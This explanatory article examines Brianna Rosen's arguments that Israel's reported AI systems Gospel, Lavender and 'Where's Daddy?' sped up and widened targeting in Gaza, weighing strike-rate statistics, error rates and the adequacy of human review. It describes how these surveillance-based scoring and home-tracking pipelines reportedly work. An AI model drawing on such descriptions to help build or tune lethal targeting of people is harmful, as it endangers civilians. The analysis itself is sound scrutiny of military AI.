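# Brianna Rosen on Israel's reported AI targeting systems in Gaza: Gospel, Lavender and "Where's Daddy?"

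## Rosen's writing and the reported Israeli systems

Brianna Rosen is a researcher on technology and war and a former US National Security Council official. Since December 2023 she has argued that artificial intelligence (AI) helped Israel attack targets in the Gaza Strip in greater numbers and faster than people could properly check. In *Unhuman Killings*, published in Just Security, she wrote that Israel's expanded use of AI in airstrikes "may partially explain" the high civilian death toll, even though people still approved the strikes.

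The software belongs to the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), which used it in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack on southern Israel on October 7, 2023. Public reporting centers on three systems. Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) processes intelligence data and recommends targets, mainly buildings and other structures. Israeli officers who spoke anonymously said Lavender scores people in Gaza by how likely they are to belong to an armed group, while the IDF calls it a database for cross-referencing intelligence. The same officers said "Where's Daddy?" alerts the military when a marked person has entered the family home. All three systems are secret, and most of what outsiders know comes from anonymous officers and short official statements.

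### Rosen and her texts

Rosen worked on national security for a decade as a US civil servant, with posts at the National Security Council and the Office of the Vice President, according to Just Security's *Brianna Rosen* page. She then earned a doctorate in public policy at the University of Oxford, held several research posts there, and directed the AI program at Just Security, a law and policy forum at New York University School of Law. She is now research director for frontier security at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), according to IAPS's *Brianna Rosen* page.

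She made her argument about Gaza, or returned to its subject, in five places:

- December 2023: the article in Just Security, which ends with twelve questions for Israel about its systems.
- March 26, 2024: Carnegie Council's *When the War Machine Decides* (2024), a podcast conversation about what outsiders do and do not know.
- April 2024: Responsible Statecraft's *Israel using secret AI tech to target Palestinians*, an interview that she gave on the day the Lavender report came out.
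- August 6, 2024: Rosen's *How to Make Military AI Governance More Robust* (2024), an article for the website War on the Rocks.
- September 12, 2024: an episode of the Just Security podcast about an international summit on military AI in Seoul.

Rosen told the Carnegie Council that her work on military AI grew out of her earlier work on the US drone program. She drew two lessons from drones. The first is that a precise weapon still kills the wrong people when the intelligence behind it is old or faulty. The second is that a debate can focus on the wrong question. In her view, years of argument about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated, drew attention away from software already in use with a "human in the loop", a person who must approve the machine's output before anyone acts on it.

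Rosen wrote the December article about four months before the Lavender report, so Gospel is the only one of the three systems in it. She does not name +972 Magazine, which had just published the main investigation of Gospel, and attributes her description of the system's data to "one report". Otherwise she relies largely on Israeli officials, citing an interview with Aviv Kochavi, who headed the IDF until January 2023, and an IDF web statement about Gospel. She also cites a 2021 study by the Gemunder Center at JINSA, a Washington think tank. Her claim that AI sped up target production therefore rests on the IDF's own statements. She had less evidence at the time for her claim that review was thin. She inferred it from the pace of the strikes and from a comment to NPR by Tal Mimran, a Hebrew University lecturer who had worked for the Israeli government on targeting, and she qualified it with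 the word "likely".

Rosen's detailed comments on Lavender are in her Responsible Statecraft interview. She stressed that the evidence was "not just +972 Magazine", because the IDF had itself commented on its use of AI. She said her concern about human review held whether or not the +972 report's most quoted detail, an officer's account of 20-second checks, proved true. She did not discuss "Where's Daddy?" in the interview.

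### From intelligence to a strike

The IDF (2024) gave its fullest public account of targeting in *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, a page published on June 18, 2024, and last updated on October 19, 2026. It describes a process with roughly four stages, and three rules of war are relevant to them.

1. An intelligence analyst studies satellite images, intercepted communications, reports from human sources, enemy documents and open sources, and judges whether an object or a person is a lawful target. The rule of distinction governs this judgment: attackers may aim only at military targets. Under the IDF's standing procedure, lawful targets are objects that make an effective contribution to military action, members of an organized armed group, and people who take a direct part in hostilities.
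2. An authorized intelligence officer approves or rejects the analyst's finding. The rule of precautions already applies here, since it obliges attackers to do what is feasible to verify a target as well as to limit harm.
3. An operational commander decides whether to strike, after hearing operational, legal, policy and humanitarian advice. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm that the commander expects is excessive for the military gain. The IDF requires a separate assessment for each strike.
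4. Planners prepare the attack. Precautions at this stage include the choice of a weapon that suits the building and its surroundings, and warnings where circumstances allow them.

Two features of these rules matter for the systems below. First, as Human Rights Watch (2024) points out, the laws of war presume that a person is a civilian when there is doubt, so an attacker needs positive grounds to treat someone as a fighter. Second, the law does not prohibit attacking a valid military target, such as a commander, in his own house, but his family and neighbors count in full in the proportionality assessment. Attacking commanders make that assessment using the information they have before the strike, and the IDF is right that a bad outcome does not by itself prove a violation.

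Gospel, Lavender and "Where's Daddy?" are all used before the commander makes a decision. Human Rights Watch therefore classes them as data-processing systems, not autonomous weapons, and Rosen made the same point about Gospel in December 2023. Software that recommends or ranks options but leaves the decision to a person is usually called a decision-support system. Human Rights Watch argues that Israeli forces violate the laws of war if officers act on such output without enough scrutiny and civilians die as a result. The legal question is therefore mainly what people did with the recommendations, and the IDF and the anonymous officers give contradictory accounts of that.

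### The two +972 and Local Call reports

Much of the detail comes from two investigations by +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language sister site Local Call. *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published in November 2023, draws on interviews with seven people who worked or had once worked in Israeli intelligence, among them staff of the air force and of military intelligence, as well as Palestinian testimony, casualty data and official statements. Some of the seven had worked on strikes in earlier Gaza operations, and part of what they described, especially about attacks on high-rise buildings, predates October 2023.

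The second investigation, *‘Lavender’* by the journalist Yuval Abraham, appeared on April 3, 2024. It drew on six intelligence officers who had all served in the current war and had first-hand involvement in using AI to generate targets, which makes it a stronger basis for claims about this war. But the number of sources varies from claim to claim. Four of the six gave the figure of about 37,000 people marked by Lavender, three described the choice of bombs, and several of the best-known details come from a single senior officer, whom Abraham calls B.

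The Guardian ran a story on Lavender the same day. It does not count as independent confirmation, because +972 had shared its officers' accounts with the newspaper, as Fortune (2024) noted. The Washington Post later added testimony of its own from three people familiar with the systems. No outsider has examined the software. Noah Sylvia's institute, the British defense think tank RUSI, is a useful witness here, since

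 its analyst had first argued that Gospel played only a limited part in targeting, and then, in RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, acknowledged that the reporting on Lavender had challenged many assumptions. The same analyst cautioned that nobody can fully gauge the reported claims unless the IDF opens its systems to inspection.

### Gospel

Gospel is the best documented of the three systems because the IDF has named it and described its purpose. *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024), a legal analysis from West Point's Lieber Institute, accepts that +972 was correct about the system's use. The IDF dates Gospel's first operational use to 2021.

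Rosen lists the systems' reported inputs as signals and human intelligence, satellite imagery, drone feeds and facial recognition databases. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* gives a similar list for the IDF's targeting directorate, including open-source information and data on the movements of individuals and large groups. The directorate dates from 2019 and has hundreds of soldiers and analysts. Its job is to build up a bank of targets before a war starts so that the air force does not run short once it begins.

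According to +972 Magazine's sources, Gospel uses this material to recommend sites to bomb, including the private homes of suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The sources also divided the targets that Israel bombs in Gaza into four kinds: ordinary military sites, tunnels, family homes, and "power targets", which are high-rises and public buildings whose destruction is supposed to put civil pressure on Hamas. Human Rights Watch treats all four as categories that Gospel identifies, whereas +972 presents them as a classification of what the air force struck and ties Gospel specifically to the homes.

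A former intelligence officer told +972 that a person then looks over the targets before each attack but "need not spend a lot of time on them". One source from the targeting directorate described working through a checklist and said superiors judged the staff by how many targets they produced. The target file gives the number of civilians an attack would probably kill, and officers compare that number with the limit in force at the time.

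The IDF's descriptions of its systems have changed in emphasis. In a statement of November 2, 2023, which +972 quotes, its spokesperson said that Gospel allowed the use of automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace", and a senior intelligence official promised great damage to the enemy with minimal damage to noncombatants. On its 2024 page, the IDF says that Gospel only suggests physical objects for an analyst to research, that the analyst must independently examine the basis of each suggestion, and that the tools cannot "select or generate targets on their own". These statements are compatible if "targets" in the first means proposals that still awaited approval. But the IDF was promoting Gospel's speed in November 2023, and Rosen accepted that description.

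### Lavender

Abraham's sources said that in earlier wars the IDF killed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and that an officer first had to "incriminate" each one, which meant cross-checking the evidence that he held that rank, then finding his address, his contact details and the times when he was at home. After October 7 the IDF extended such attacks to every member of Hamas's military wing. The list had tens of thousands of names, far too many to check this way, so officers turned to Lavender.

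As the officers describe the system, specialists feed it data about known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. The software finds characteristics that these people share, searches for them in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and gives almost every resident a rating from 1 to 100. Officers then choose a threshold above which a person becomes a potential target. A lower threshold produces more names, and B. said the threshold changed during the war.

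In February 2023 the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, the IDF's signals intelligence unit, publicly described much the same design in a lecture about a machine that rates people by their similarity to known militants. Human Rights Watch identifies the method as "positive unlabeled learning" and believes the machine was either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. The training data contain some confirmed cases, here the known militants, and many people whose status is unknown. The software estimates which of those people belong with the confirmed cases. The score therefore measures a person's similarity to people already on a list and is not evidence that the person has fought.

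It is less certain which characteristics Lavender uses. In a 2021 book, the commander of Unit 8200 gave the examples of being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often, but did not mention Lavender by name. According to The Jerusalem Post, The Washington Post's sources later linked similar factors directly to Lavender and added appearance in Hamas files. In her Responsible Statecraft interview, Rosen said that if the characteristics were this broad, the system would misidentify many civilians, since displaced people in Gaza move constantly.

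Intelligence officers used Lavender and reportedly received phone numbers and home addresses along with its scores. Abraham's sources said that the IDF at first used the system only as an aid, but about two weeks into the war, after staff had checked a sample by hand, it gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the lists. From then on, the sources said, officers only had to check that a junior suspect was male before his name went to the tracking software.

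The IDF denied this the same day, telling the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence on members of armed groups, that it was not a list of people eligible for attack, and that analysts had to verify each target independently. It added that it used no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one.

This last denial is hard to reconcile with the 2023 lecture, in which a serving officer said that such a system had helped to identify Hamas missile squad commanders in 2021. The claim about independent checks does not necessarily conflict with what Abraham's sources said they did on shift, because the IDF cites its directives, and officers can neglect a directive that is in force. However, those sources also said that the approval came from the army itself, which is incompatible with the IDF's account.

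### "Where's Daddy?"

Once Lavender had marked a person, the IDF still had to find him. Abraham's sources said surveillance systems could automatically link almost anyone in Gaza to a family house. They said several programs, including "Where's Daddy?", followed thousands of people at once and alerted a targeting officer when one of them came home. The officer then marked the house for bombing.

On this account, the tracking system used lists of names and the location of mobile phones. In the first two weeks, the lists held several thousand people, including Hamas's elite Nukhba force, its anti-tank operatives and anyone who had entered Israel on October 7. One source said the lists later included everyone Lavender had marked. Relatively junior officers could add names. Another passage in the same report describes a source who added about 1,200 new targets on his own initiative because the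 number of attacks had fallen.

After an alert, officers still had to choose a bomb and use software to estimate how many civilians were in the house. Three sources said the bomb was usually unguided if the suspect was junior. The software took the number of residents from before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighborhood's population that had supposedly left, so a house of ten people in a half-empty district counted as a house of five. The sources said nobody watched the house to check the figure.

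Some evidence about this stage comes from outside the officers' testimony. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military was using a tool that did what "Where's Daddy?" reportedly does, but could not confirm any other technical detail. In May 2024 it also found data, apparently published by mistake, in the source code of the IDF's evacuation website. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks and gave population figures for them consistent with a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch could not establish for certain what the military used the data for, but they resemble press descriptions of the system that monitored evacuation.

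The IDF does not mention "Where's Daddy?" in its April 2024 reply or on its later page. It answers the charge about homes in general terms, denying any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their houses and saying that commanders weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike individually.

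## Faster target generation and a larger pool of targets

Rosen argues that Israel used to run out of targets during its wars in Gaza because analysts needed so much time to find each one. AI removed that limit, so the air force could keep striking at a high rate. It also changed which people were worth attacking. The IDF would not normally have spent scarce resources on a junior operative, whose death brings little military gain, but it had less reason to hold back when a machine did much of the work. Rosen concludes that AI raised the tempo of strikes and enlarged the target pool, which is the set of people and places that a military is willing and able to attack at a given time.

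There is good evidence that finding targets used to be a bottleneck. According to a Carnegie Endowment (2025) article on data in war, modern air forces need "whole organizational structures devoted to finding targets". Intelligence officers who served in earlier Gaza wars told +972 Magazine that the air force ran out of targets of military value after attacking 100 to 200 targets a day for three weeks in 2014 and for 10 days in 2021.

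The shortage returned in October 2023. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) retells a newspaper account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. Herzi Halevi, then head of the IDF, reported that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. Halevi replied that there were not that many approved targets. Netanyahu reportedly dismissed this and told him to bring down buildings. If the account is accurate, it supports Rosen on the shortage, but it also means that Israel's political leadership was demanding far more destruction before anyone had found the targets for it.

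### Kochavi's figures

Rosen's best-known evidence for the speed of AI is a remark by Aviv Kochavi, the former IDF chief, in a 2023 interview. He said that the IDF used to produce 50 targets in Gaza a year, but that once it switched on its AI "machine" in the 2021 war, the machine generated 100 new targets a day, half of which the IDF attacked. Taken literally, these figures imply a 730-fold increase in the daily rate.

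The comparison is weaker than it looks, because 50 targets a year cannot have been the IDF's normal output. Israel attacked about 1,500 targets in 2012 and more than 5,000 in 2014, far more than it could have identified at that pace. In +972 Magazine's translation of the interview, Kochavi says "there were times" when the IDF created 50 targets per year, which suggests that he was describing slow periods. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, relays reporting of a much smaller but still large tenfold gain, from 10 targets in 10 days to 100 in the same time.

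Rosen quoted Kochavi correctly in December 2023, but she misstated him in her March 2024 conversation with the Carnegie Council, saying that Israel had in the past "used AI to generate 50 targets a year". Kochavi was describing the time before the machine when he gave that figure, so she turned a comparison between people and AI into one between older and newer AI. She added, without giving a source, that the daily number was "likely exponentially higher now".

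Kochavi's figures also allow a rough estimate of the machine's share of the strikes in 2021. At 100 targets a day, the machine could have produced about 1,100 new targets during the 11-day war, and the IDF would have attacked about 550 of them. That is a little over a third of the 1,500 targets the IDF attacked in all. The rest presumably came from the bank that analysts had built up beforehand. The true share could be higher, since the IDF's targeting directorate had existed since 2019 and may have used AI to fill the bank.

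### Strike rates in five wars

In Just Security, Rosen cites two totals for the current war. The IDF boasted of more than 12,000 targets "completed" in the first 27 days, and Israel attacked roughly 25,000 targets in just over two months, which she calls "more than four times as many as in previous wars in Gaza". She repeated this comparison in March and April 2024.

The "four times" figure compares totals from wars of different lengths. It fits a comparison with the 2014 war, when Israel struck between 5,266 and 6,231 targets in 51 days. The same total would be almost 17 times that of the 11-day war in 2021. A daily rate is a fairer measure and can be calculated from the strike counts that +972 Magazine collected.

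| War | Targets attacked | Days | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 2023, to November 10 | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

Israel therefore attacked targets about 2.3 times as fast in the first five weeks of this war as in 2012, and about three times as fast as in 2021. The rate was close to four times as high only in comparison with 2014, the slowest of the earlier wars. Rosen's claim about tempo still holds, but the increase is smaller than her wording suggests.

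The duration of the bombing is better evidence for her claim than the totals are. The IDF attacked 2,687 targets in the first five days, or 537 a day, and then averaged about 410 a day for the next 30. According to the officers, the IDF had run out of listed targets within weeks in 2014 and 2021, even though it was attacking far fewer a day. Israel must have been finding new targets very quickly this time, and a senior officer in charge of the target bank had told The Jerusalem Post earlier in 2023 that AI now allowed the military to generate targets faster than it attacked them.

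Rosen's claim that Israel no longer ran out of targets needs some refinement. Noah Sylvia of RUSI writes that the IDF apparently did use up its banked targets, then moved toward "dynamic" strikes, in which forces find a target and attack it in real time. AI can speed up that work, but new targets also come from other sources. Sylvia lists ground troops among those who supply intelligence, and after the ground invasion began, the air force also bombed in support of soldiers in the field.

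The 2021 figure does not fit a simple link between AI and the pace of strikes. The IDF says it first used Gospel operationally that year, and Kochavi's machine was producing 100 targets a day, yet Israel struck fewer targets per day than in 2012 or 2008–09. A supply of machine-generated targets evidently did not force the air force to attack faster. Between 2021 and 2023 the software may have improved, and the IDF certainly used it more widely, but Israel's leaders had also decided to fight a very different kind of war.

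### Policy and the choice of targets

The number of targets attacked does not show how many of them AI proposed. Rosen seems aware of this gap, because in one of the twelve questions at the end of her December article she asks how many targets systems such as Gospel generate per day and what percentage the military approves. The IDF statement she cites gives neither number.

The early strikes show how much depended on policy. On October 11, 2023, the IDF's spokesperson said 1,329 of the first 2,687 targets, about half, were "power targets", the category of high-rises and public buildings. Israel had bombed four such buildings in the last days of the 2014 war and nine in 2021. In 2023 the IDF counted 312 in a single neighborhood of Gaza City. One neighborhood is unlikely to contain that many high-rises, so the category had probably widened as well.

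One officer who had worked on power targets in earlier wars told +972 Magazine that his superiors asked for high-rises with "half a floor" that analysts could attribute to Hamas. Another said that Hamas was everywhere in Gaza, so anyone who wanted to turn a high-rise into a target could do so. By their account, the number of power targets depended mainly on how weak a connection to Hamas the military would accept, and Israel could have found many of them without AI. The IDF denies that the buildings were a pretext. The air force's chief of staff said that every attack had a legitimate military target, but acknowledged that the air force had struck whole neighborhoods "on a large scale and not in a surgical manner". Gospel may have recommended some of these buildings, but +972 ties the system specifically to private homes.

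Extending the targeting to junior operatives also required an order. A security official who had taken part in earlier operations said that the IDF did not regularly mark the homes of junior Hamas members in those operations. If a strike on a house would probably kill up to five civilians, commanders approved it only when they knew that a senior Hamas figure lived there. Another source said that after October 7, a senior intelligence officer told his staff that the goal was to "kill as many Hamas operatives as possible". The officers Abraham interviewed likewise placed the decision to attack every member of Hamas's military wing before the turn to Lavender.

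Later testimony supports this. In *‘NAZA’*, Abraham and Szor (2026) introduce their documentary of the same name, for which they interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. They say the film is about orders and policies, and they quote an officer who cleared strikes on families as saying that "the objective is to destroy". A military official objected, in i24NEWS's *IDF* (2026), that targeting has seven stages and that the witnesses all served in the first, with no access to the later ones. That would limit what they know about final approval, but it would matter less for the question here, since people in the first stage are well placed to describe what they were ordered to look for. The objection also conflicts with the filmmakers' account that some of the soldiers gave the clearance to bomb.

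Rosen can reasonably reply that she never claimed AI was the only cause. Her December article also cites anonymous Israeli officials who said the IDF was now hitting targets it would once have thought too minor to justify the risk to civilians, and she calls the various explanations compatible. Her argument needs only the weaker claim that AI made such a policy feasible. Officers cannot carry out an order to attack tens of thousands of people in their homes unless they can identify the people and find the homes. The officers' testimony to +972 supports her claim, since they said that most senior Hamas officials go into tunnels when a war starts, and that a system like Gospel makes it possible to locate and attack the homes of relatively junior men instead.

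It is unclear what Israel would have done without the software. Netanyahu's reported answer to Halevi suggests that it might have bombed buildings with even less selection. Ben Daniel disagrees, arguing that the army needed targets it could approve one at a time, and that AI supplied so many that mass bombardment looked like thousands of separate, lawful decisions. Halevi's reply that he lacked *approved* targets fits this argument, but it comes from the second day of a long war. Ben Daniel goes further than Rosen in saying that Israel could not have killed on this scale without AI. His evidence is largely the jump from a shortage of targets in October to 15,000 by November 10, but looser rules alone could have produced part of that jump.

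### From junior operatives to people with no links to Hamas

Rosen's description of the larger pool of targets changed in the spring of 2024. In December 2023, and again in the March podcast, she referred to "junior operatives". On April 3, the day the Lavender report appeared, she told Responsible Statecraft that the IDF could now go after targets "with tenuous or no connections at all to Hamas".

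This is a much more serious charge, and her explanation does not apply to it. She said the IDF would not normally pursue these people because their deaths have little effect on military objectives. That makes sense for low-ranking fighters, whom the law allows Israel to attack. But a person with no connection to an armed group is a civilian, and the IDF may not target him, however easily it can find him.

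The Lavender report offers some support for the stronger claim. Its sources said that the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases and that officers adopted its lists anyway. One source also described shifts in Lavender's threshold, and a lower threshold brings in people who resemble known militants less closely. Palestinian witnesses had told +972 Magazine in 2023 that some of the families killed in their homes included no members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The testimony suggests that unaffiliated people entered the pool through error and loose criteria, and that the IDF tolerated this. Rosen's sentence can be read as saying that commanders chose to pursue people they knew had no links to Hamas, which the testimony does not establish.

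### The systems' share of the targets

Reporting since 2024 has made it harder to doubt that AI was involved, but it has not given a percentage for AI's role. The strongest statement is in Abraham's Lavender report, whose sources said that in the first weeks of the war the army "almost completely relied" on the system, which marked as many as 37,000 people. That is more than the number of targets Israel attacked in the first two months, so it must be the size of the target pool, not a count of strikes.

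Sylvia, who had been skeptical about Gospel's importance, concluded in 2024 that the IDF had used AI to "expand and expedite" its targeting. He reasoned partly that people could hardly have created, or at least thoroughly analyzed, so many targets by themselves. Rosen makes the same inference from the number of targets, so Sylvia's agreement adds an expert's judgment but little new evidence. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) cites New York Times reporting that AI was part of Israel's process for identifying potential targets, and also quotes the IDF's statement that its information systems are "merely tools".

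Steven Feldstein, a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, raises a different problem with measuring AI's share. In the podcast *AI Targeting Systems Are Coming—But Not as Fast as You Think* (Klonick, Feldstein and Patja, 2026), he argues that AI targeting requires a whole infrastructure that takes years and a great deal of money to build, so most countries will acquire it slowly. A military first needs deep surveillance, because targets move and old information misleads. It also needs algorithms trained for the place where it is fighting. Image-recognition models for the US military's Maven system succeeded about 70 percent of the time in desert terrain but less than 30 percent of the time in places like the Philippines. The military then needs storage and computing power, software that turns the results into decisions, and enough aircraft, drones or missiles to act on them.

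Israel is one of his main examples. He says its intelligence services were intercepting about a million Palestinian phone calls a day, and Unit 8200 ran out of server space. It turned to Microsoft, which stored the data in the Netherlands and Ireland. According to Ynet's *The first AI war?*, Microsoft later blocked the unit from the services involved after discovering that the unit had used them for mass surveillance of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank.

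Feldstein's account gives Rosen's phrase "force multiplier" a more exact meaning. Gospel and Lavender could multiply Israel's targets because Israel had watched Gaza for decades, could pay for the computing, and faced no serious air defenses. The same software would have done much less for a military without those advantages. The rise from 136 targets a day to 429 therefore measures the output of the whole apparatus, including its analysts, aircraft and rules about whom to attack, and no published figure isolates AI's contribution.

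## Machine errors and human review

In her second link, on what happens between the machine's output and the strike, Rosen argues that the systems make mistakes and that human approval does not reliably catch them. In December 2023 she had no error rate for Gospel and no detailed account of the checks, so she wrote mainly about what "may" go wrong. Officers have since described specific faults and shortcuts, some of which match the problems she listed. Other problems on her list are still inferences from AI in general.

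### Sources of error

Rosen's most concrete worry is that the criteria for a militant are too broad. In her Responsible Statecraft interview, she gave the examples of carrying a weapon, being in a WhatsApp group with someone linked to Hamas, and moving house a lot. She was right to put this as a "what if", because at the time the last two were known only from a 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, the commander of Unit 8200, which Abraham had cited. A later Washington Post investigation, republished by the NZ Herald, tied both to Lavender itself. Carrying a weapon is not among the criteria listed in either the book or the investigation.

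Membership in one WhatsApp group would probably not have been enough to mark someone. Sariel writes of "hundreds and thousands" of features, and Abraham's sources said a high rating required several. The greater danger is that the war changed what the features indicated. If a model learned before the war that militants often change address, it would also raise the scores of displaced civilians, and at a fixed threshold more of them would become potential targets.

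Outdated information is the fault with the most direct testimony. B., the senior officer in Abraham's report, said most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, an older brother or "just a random man", whom the military then bombed at home with his family. One person also told the Post that some soldiers had begun to worry that nobody was confirming whether the people they had identified were still active members.

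Rosen's example of biased data was facial recognition, which research has found to be less accurate for people of color. The reporting on Gaza so far gives little support for this concern. A soldier told the Post that the IDF matched photos of people in their homes against images of Hamas members, and that the matches seemed accurate. The Post found a clearer weakness in the software for processing Arabic. An internal audit concluded that some systems missed important slang, and two sources said that one such program was less accurate than a human officer. Hamas members often used *batikh*, the word for watermelon, as code for a bomb, and the software could not distinguish the two meanings.

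Rosen's warning that AI systems may "hallucinate" is her weakest point. Hallucination is mainly a fault of generative models, which compose text or images and can make up facts. No source she cites shows that Gospel was such a model, and the Post describes it as software built on hundreds of predictive algorithms. The typical error of these algorithms is a false match. Noah Sylvia of RUSI uses "hallucinations" loosely for these false positives. Rosen's warning is more relevant to newer systems. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) cites reports that US forces used a targeting system integrated with Claude, a generative model, in their 2026 campaign against Iran.

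Rosen's best documentary evidence is a passage in JINSA's *Gaza Conflict 2021 Assessment* (2021), which otherwise praises Israel's use of AI. It reports that the IDF lacked data to teach its algorithms what is *not* a target, because it had not kept records of the candidates that analysts examined and rejected. A classifier normally learns from examples of both targets and non-targets. Human Rights Watch thinks Lavender and Gospel probably both use positive unlabeled learning, a method designed for data without confirmed negatives, so the missing records do not make such a system useless. But its developers have to make assumptions about how many of the unlabeled cases are targets, and they cannot directly count how often the system flags something an analyst would reject.

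JINSA was describing the 2021 system, and its examples, command centers and rocket launchers, are closer to Gospel's targets than to Lavender's. Rosen correctly describes the gap as a past limitation and offers no evidence that it still existed in 2023. But if the later testimony about Lavender is right, hurried review would have recreated the gap, because an officer who checks only a suspect's sex produces almost no information about which men the system has marked wrongly. Sylvia saw no sign that the IDF was correcting its models during the war.

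Rosen also says that errors compound when AI performs several steps in a row. For a strike on a junior suspect's home to hit the intended man, he had to belong to the armed group, the phone had to be his, and he had to be in the house. If each of these were independently true 90 percent of the time, all three would be true only 73 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Only the rate for membership in the group comes from testimony, and the other two are illustrative.

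### What the Lavender figures measure

Three numbers from Abraham's report have dominated the discussion of Lavender.

- **Up to 37,000 people.** Four of the six officers gave this as the number of Palestinians whom Lavender marked as suspected militants. B. said it was the peak, and that the number "changed all the time" with the threshold. The IDF denies that such a kill list exists.
- **About 10 percent error.** Intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred marked people and found that the system had identified membership of Hamas correctly in 90 percent of cases.
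- **About 20 seconds per target.** B. said this was how long he spent on each name, to make sure that the person was a man. The military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women in their ranks, so a woman on the list meant that the machine had probably made a mistake.

Together, the first two figures suggest that Lavender marked about 3,700 people who did not belong to Hamas's military wing. If the sample contained 300 people, the true error rate could, through chance alone, be anywhere from about 7 to 13 percent, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. The estimate also assumes that the error rate was the same at the peak as in the sample, although a lower threshold would normally produce more mistakes.

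Responsible Statecraft calls the 10 percent a "false positive rate", but in statistics that term means the share of all nonmembers whom a system wrongly marks. By that measure, 3,700 mistakes among Gaza's 2.3 million residents would be a rate of less than 0.2 percent. A system can therefore wrongly mark a very small share of civilians even when those mistakes make up a tenth of its list.

The estimate of 3,700 people marked by mistake is neither a minimum nor a maximum for civilian deaths. The report gives no figure for how many of the 37,000 potential targets the IDF attacked. The IDF may never have attacked some of the people marked by mistake, while a strike on one of them could kill a whole family. Civilians also died in strikes on men whom Lavender had identified correctly.

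The 20-second figure is also easy to overinterpret. At that pace, one person could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or less than nine days of nonstop work, but this calculation doesn't show how many people died. B. was describing his own practice at one stage of the process, and he said permission to bomb still depended on an examination of the expected civilian harm. Abraham's summary attributes the figure to one source, but Human Rights Watch's 2026 briefing says "intelligence officers" reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name.

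Rosen pointed out on the day the report appeared that the error rate also depends on how a militant is defined. One of Abraham's sources, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the training data included employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry and civil defense workers, whom he did not consider militants. B. said that when the military defined an operative more broadly, Lavender flagged police officers and civil defense staff.

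If the people who checked the sample used a similarly broad definition, they would have counted some of these workers as correct. If, for illustration, a fifth of the "correct" names were people whom the law protects as civilians, the error rate would be 28 percent instead of 10 for the same software and list.

### Automation bias and the order not to check

Rosen attributes weak review mainly to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. In the interview, she says this risk is "clearly at play" and refers to numerous academic studies without naming any.

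Experiments support the general idea, but the effect varies from person to person. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task with a national security setting. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to rely on it too much, and this tendency leveled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public, and no lives were at stake, so the experiment cannot show how Israeli officers behaved. Still, its result fits an intelligence officer's statement in the Post investigation in the NZ Herald that soldiers with poor training in the technology had sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions at all.

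Yet automation bias explains only part of what Abraham's sources described. Automation bias means trusting the machine too much, but these officers knew about the 10 percent error rate and said the army had decided to accept it. "Mistakes were treated statistically," one said. Their superiors reportedly told them to treat Lavender's output as an order and kept demanding more targets. B. did "dozens" of 20-second checks a day. Even 90 would have taken only half an hour, so the checks were short by design. But he also expressed trust in the system, saying it had "proven itself" and that he preferred it to a grieving soldier.

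This distinction affects the remedy, because training can reduce automation bias but will not change an order to skip the checks. RUSI's Sylvia similarly attributes the hurried reviews to a likely mix of automation bias, pressure to approve targets and fatigue.

The Post's sources also said that reports to senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. A commander who wanted to be more skeptical of AI would not have known which findings to question.

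### How much review took place

The IDF replies that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. It told Abraham that officers "incriminate" suspects and AI tools only assist them, and told the Post that the tools had made the human-led process more accurate.

Some experts also think that the press reports leave out later checks. One is Tal Mimran, whose comment to NPR about constrained reviews Rosen had used as evidence. He and Gal Dahan wrote that tools like Lavender and Gospel are only "a very preliminary" part of targeting. According to Christopher Elliott's summary of their account in *Expedient or Reckless*, legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers examine the recommendations in a "target room". Mimran says that they sometimes reject them. Sylvia's later article for the IEMed yearbook (2025) also describes analysis as a step between the system's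 output and a possible strike.

Elliott, a war crimes researcher, thinks that, for the most part, the IDF describes how the process is supposed to work, while the anonymous officers describe what happened in the first weeks of the war. He notes that the IDF did not explicitly deny the 20-second check.

Elliott supports this by estimating how long lawyers had to review each target. The air force said it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and Elliott guesses that about ten lawyers were on duty to review targets at any one time. Each lawyer would then have had about 17 minutes per target, or about 27 minutes using the IDF spokesperson's lower count of 2,687 targets in five days. Elliott finds a diligent review at this pace implausible, but the IDF had prepared many of the early targets before the war. In a comment on the article, a former military lawyer named Cox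 objected that not every target file needs a lawyer's review and that Elliott had relied too readily on anonymous sources.

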